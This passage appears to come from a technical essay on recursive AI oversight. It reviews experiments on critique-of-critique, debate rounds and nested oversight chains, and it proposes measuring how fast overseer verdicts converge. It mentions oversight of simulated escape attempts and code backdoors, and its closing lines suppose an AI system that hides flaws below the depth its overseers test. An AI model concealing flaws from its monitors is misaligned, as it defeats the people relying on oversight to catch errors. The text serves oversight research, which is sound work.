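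Potapczynski and colleagues could also check their results independently, by computing the exact answer on the smaller datasets and testing predictions against held-out data on all of them. Nobody can compute the limit verdict of an infinite tower of real overseers. The nearest equivalent check would be to train one model on roulette estimates and another on fixed-depth verdicts, with the same number of overseer calls, and test both on programs with known bugs. The engineer would also have to measure how fast the verdicts settle, because no theorem gives their convergence rate as one does for conjugate gradients.

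## How quickly do verdicts settle as levels of oversight are added?

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the contraction factor c for a real tower of overseers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that report average accuracy after each level of critique or round of debate. In most of them, the first check changes accuracy a lot and later checks change it little, as would happen if c were small. But a tower whose overseers mostly repeat the verdicts they receive could produce much the same pattern.

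If every level multiplied the distance to the limit by c, each change in accuracy would be c times the one before. Dividing one change by the previous one therefore gives a rough estimate of c.

### Critiques of critiques

In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer multiple-choice exam questions, 64 for each of five tasks. A critic then read two people's answers, with their reasoning, and gave her own answer. A second-level critic read the same two answers and two critiques of them. On two tasks, a third-level critic also read two second-level critiques.

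Another experiment used questions on which AI models did better than the participants. AI models wrote the answers and the lower critiques, and a person gave the final verdict. This is closer to the engineer's tower, where a human stays at the top and the AI levels are below her. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers in both experiments:

| Task | Who wrote the lower levels | No critique | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Successive changes |
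|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | People | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 | +9.0, +2.8, +6.3 |
| Mathematics | People | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 | +16.2, +8.1, +3.1 |
| Chinese reading | People | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | | +7.1, +5.7 |
| Figure puzzles | People | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | | +10.0, +4.7 |
| Civil service exam | People | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | | +14.7, +1.6 |
| Harder mathematics | Small Qwen model | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 | +9.4, +3.1, −1.6 |
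| Harder mathematics | Large Qwen model | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 | +25.0, +1.6, −4.7 |
| Harder English | Small Qwen model | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | +25.0, +7.8, −3.1 |
| Harder English | Large Qwen model | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 | +32.8, −3.1, +7.8 |

The ratios in the first mathematics row, 0.50 and 0.39, look like those of a contraction. But the English row above it has ratios of 0.31 and 2.2, and in three of the last four rows the third level made people less accurate. With 64 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 3 to 6 points, which is too large to estimate c precisely from these data. The last gain in the first mathematics row, for example, is equivalent to two questions.

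Part of the early gain also comes from extra work, since a critic draws on two answers as well as her own thinking. Wen and colleagues therefore compared the levels at equal effort, by taking majority votes among seven plain answers, five critiques or three second-level critiques. In mathematics, the accuracies at successive levels were 85.9%, 88.3%, 91.2% and 93.8%. Each level still helped, and the gains of 2.3, 2.9 and 2.6 points no longer shrank.

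The amount of work required is more encouraging. A first-level critique takes three pieces of work in total, a second-level one takes five and a third-level one takes seven, because both critics at a level read the same material. The total therefore grows linearly, as it would in a chain, even though each critic reads two others. Any s below 1 keeps the average total finite.

### AI critics that mostly agree with what they read

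When AI models filled every role, further critique usually made little difference. On hard questions from a mathematics benchmark, Qwen2.5 14B scored 31.7%, 34.6%, 35.2% and 35.9% from the plain answer to the third level. Gemma2 9B scored 22.8%, 26.1%, 26.9% and 27.3%. On a test of common misconceptions, Gemma's changes were +15.2, −5.3 and +2.6 points, which is how a tower that overshoots and then settles would behave. (Wen and colleagues selected questions that the models usually got wrong, so part of the first gain may be regression to the mean.)

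The flat scores might seem to suggest a tower close to its limit, but another of their results points to a different explanation. It gives the accuracy of Qwen's critics according to whether the two items they were judging were right:

| Level of critic | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 55.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 97.1% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 52.3% | 1.3% |

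If these figures were exactly 100%, 50% and 0%, average accuracy would stay at its starting value at every level. The changes would average zero, but the tower would only be passing its base answer upward.

The real critics may be less deferential than this. Questions on which both items are right are probably easier, so a critic who ignored the items would also do better on them. Gemma's results are still worrying, because the gap between its accuracy with two right items and with two wrong ones rose from 51 points at the first level to 85 and then 90. If that reflects growing deference, Gemma resembles the tower of increasingly deferential overseers, whose limit depends on the base answer.

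### More rounds of debate

The longest series comes from *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), in which a small Qwen model judged attempts to make AI systems misbehave. Agreement is on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and costs are in hundredths of a cent:

| Rounds | Agreement | Change | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.571 | | 1.24 |
| 1 | 0.696 | +0.125 | 2.87 |
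| 2 | 0.714 | +0.019 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 0.733 | +0.019 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 0.726 | −0.007 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 0.722 | −0.004 | 4.66 |

The ratios of successive changes are 0.15, 1.0, −0.4 and 0.5, so no single value of c fits them. The paper attributes the late decline to noise and accumulating errors, though changes this small could also be due to chance.

Most other experiments found little benefit from extra rounds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI judges did best after one or two rounds of a possible six, and the weaker judges got worse after that. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found no improvement from extra turns. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) found no significant difference between two turns and four, but they used 100 grade-school mathematics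 problems, which they note may be too simple to need more turns.

Results are similar when models discuss a question among themselves. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models reached their best accuracy, 79.7%, after a single round, and one of them sometimes got stuck in a loop in longer discussions. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three models discussed 50 graduate-level science questions, and their accuracy and agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round. Debaters' confidence can instead change by larger amounts as a debate continues. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), it rose from 49.7% to 52.1% and then to 58.6%.

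Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used more recent models, released in 2025 and early 2026. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The judge saw the solution alone, or with one critique, or with a full debate including rebuttals. These are the judges' error rates:

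| Stronger model and judge | Solution alone | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 37.0% | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 21.7% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 16.7% | 18.0% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | 25.1% | 22.6% | 22.4% |

In the first three rows, the second change is less than a tenth of the first. That would make c very small, but a rebuttal only adds more argument from the same two debaters, whereas a new level of a tower would check the critic's work. The last two rows are nearly flat because those critics were no better than their judges at spotting errors, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critique was present.

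Extra rounds may matter more in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, and a rebuttal gave no further advantage in preliminary tests. A rebuttal did help when they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. During training, the critic also went from often conceding that a solution was right to rarely doing so. The value of c may therefore differ between judges and change during training.

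### Chains of stronger and stronger systems

In nested oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that every step must succeed, so it multiplies the steps' success probabilities. For a gap of 400 Elo points, it estimates that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time against a simulated escape attempt, 10.0% in finding hidden backdoors in code, 13.5% in the party game Mafia and 51.7% in debate, where a judge could score 50% by guessing. The experiments covered only single steps, and the estimates for longer chains come from multiplying probabilities.

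Adding steps makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. With one set of illustrative values from the paper, the probability of overall success is 15% with one step, 18% with two, 16% with three and 3% with ten. It tends to zero as the number of steps grows. Randomized truncation would estimate this limit correctly, but that wouldn't help someone find the best number of steps.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for a person who questions an AI system about a claim and rejects it as soon as one check fails. Extra checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a true claim has a 97% chance of passing each check, it has a 74% chance of passing all of ten checks and a 22% chance of passing all of fifty.

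### What average accuracy hides

Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual verdicts change. In the Opus test, adding rebuttals changed the error rate by 0.8 points but flipped 7 of 119 verdicts, four in one direction and three in the other. When the judge was instead given the proposer's defense of its solution and no critique, 42 of 119 verdicts flipped, but the error rate changed by only 6.7 points.

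The variance of randomized truncation depends on how many verdicts flip, because changes in opposite directions don't cancel when squared. For yes-or-no verdicts, the mean squared change is the fraction that flips, which was 0.059 for the Opus rebuttals. The critique before them moved the error rate by 17 points, so it must have flipped at least about 17% of verdicts. The mean squared change therefore fell to at most 0.35 of its previous value. This is the closest these experiments come to estimating c², but it is a single ratio, and some of the flips may be noise from rerunning the judge.

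Two or three levels can't establish a rate. Suppose the distance to the limit at level n is 1/(n + 1). The first three corrections are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, with ratios of 0.33 and 0.5. An engineer who stopped there might estimate c at about 0.4, but the later ratios keep rising toward 1.

Verdicts can also settle on the wrong answer. When both items were wrong, Qwen's critics almost never recovered. After a full debate, the Gemini judge's only remaining errors were approvals of wrong solutions. On the visual puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who made this mistake had usually accepted the proposer's rule without testing it properly. Another overseer who accepted the same rule would not change the verdict.

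### Measuring c directly

An engineer could measure c for her own tower with, say, 200 programs, some with known bugs. She would have the overseers judge each program at every depth from 0 to 5 and give their verdicts as probabilities. She would reuse the same subquestions and random seeds at every depth, so that only the added level could change the verdict. For each level, she would record the average of Δ_n² over the programs and the extra compute the level required.

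The ratio of successive mean squared changes estimates c², and the ratio of successive costs estimates b. The variance and cost can both be finite only if c²b < 1, so the mean squared change times the cost should fall with each level. For example, if the mean squared change falls to 0.4 of its previous value while the cost doubles, s has to be between 0.4 and 0.5.

With b = 2, the six towers contain 120 overseers per program, so the test needs 24,000 calls. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judging a solution without a critique cost about $0.016 with the larger Qwen judge and $0.43 with Opus 4.5. At those prices, the test would cost about $400 to $10,000.

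She should also run each tower twice, with base answers of 0 and 1, to distinguish real convergence from the kind of deference that Wen and colleagues' results suggest. In the running example, the gap between the two verdicts shrinks to 3% by depth 5, but it stays at 100% in a tower where each level only copies the verdict below.

Human overseers make the test harder because they can't repeat their random errors. If each verdict has an independent error with variance σ², the mean squared change never falls below 2σ², however many levels the tower has. The engineer should not subtract this amount, because actual runs would contain the same noise and multiply it by the same large weights. People also change with practice, so she would need to repeat the test from time to time. Jain and colleagues found that, as their raters gained experience, even the best form of AI assistance stopped helping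 and some other forms became harmful.

Assuming a single c for all programs can also mislead. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes a similar problem with repeated attempts at a task. The failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems falls much more slowly because the hardest ones come to dominate it. Suppose c is 0.5 for 90% of programs and 0.95 for the rest, with the same initial distance of 0.4. Over five levels, the ratio of mean squared changes rises only from 0.25 to 0.28, and the test gives c as about 0.51. An engineer who then chose s = 0.5 would have infinite variance on the slow tenth of her programs, which need s above 0.90. Plotting the changes for each program separately might reveal this group.

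### Reversals that the test would miss

Suppose one program in 1,000 has a flaw that only level 8 exposes, where the verdict drops from 1 to 0. A test that ends at level 5 can't detect this. Even if the engineer extended the test to level 8, there would be an 82% chance that none of her 200 programs had such a flaw.

With s = 0.5, Russian roulette returns 1 for the flawed program in 255 runs out of 256, and −255 in the remaining one. The average is correctly 0, but the variance is 255. This program alone adds about 0.26 to the average variance across all 1,000 programs, while an ordinary program in the running example has a variance of 0.32. If the flaw appeared only at level 20, it would add more than 1,000 to the average.

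For the variance to stay finite, the rate of complete reversals at level n must shrink faster than s^n, and a test of 200 programs can't establish that. Even if the test finds no reversals at some level, the true rate there could still be as high as about 1.5%. An AI system that learned how deep the test goes could also hide its flaws below that depth. The engineer could plant deep flaws in a few programs and test those to many more levels, but this would test only for the kinds of flaw she had thought of.
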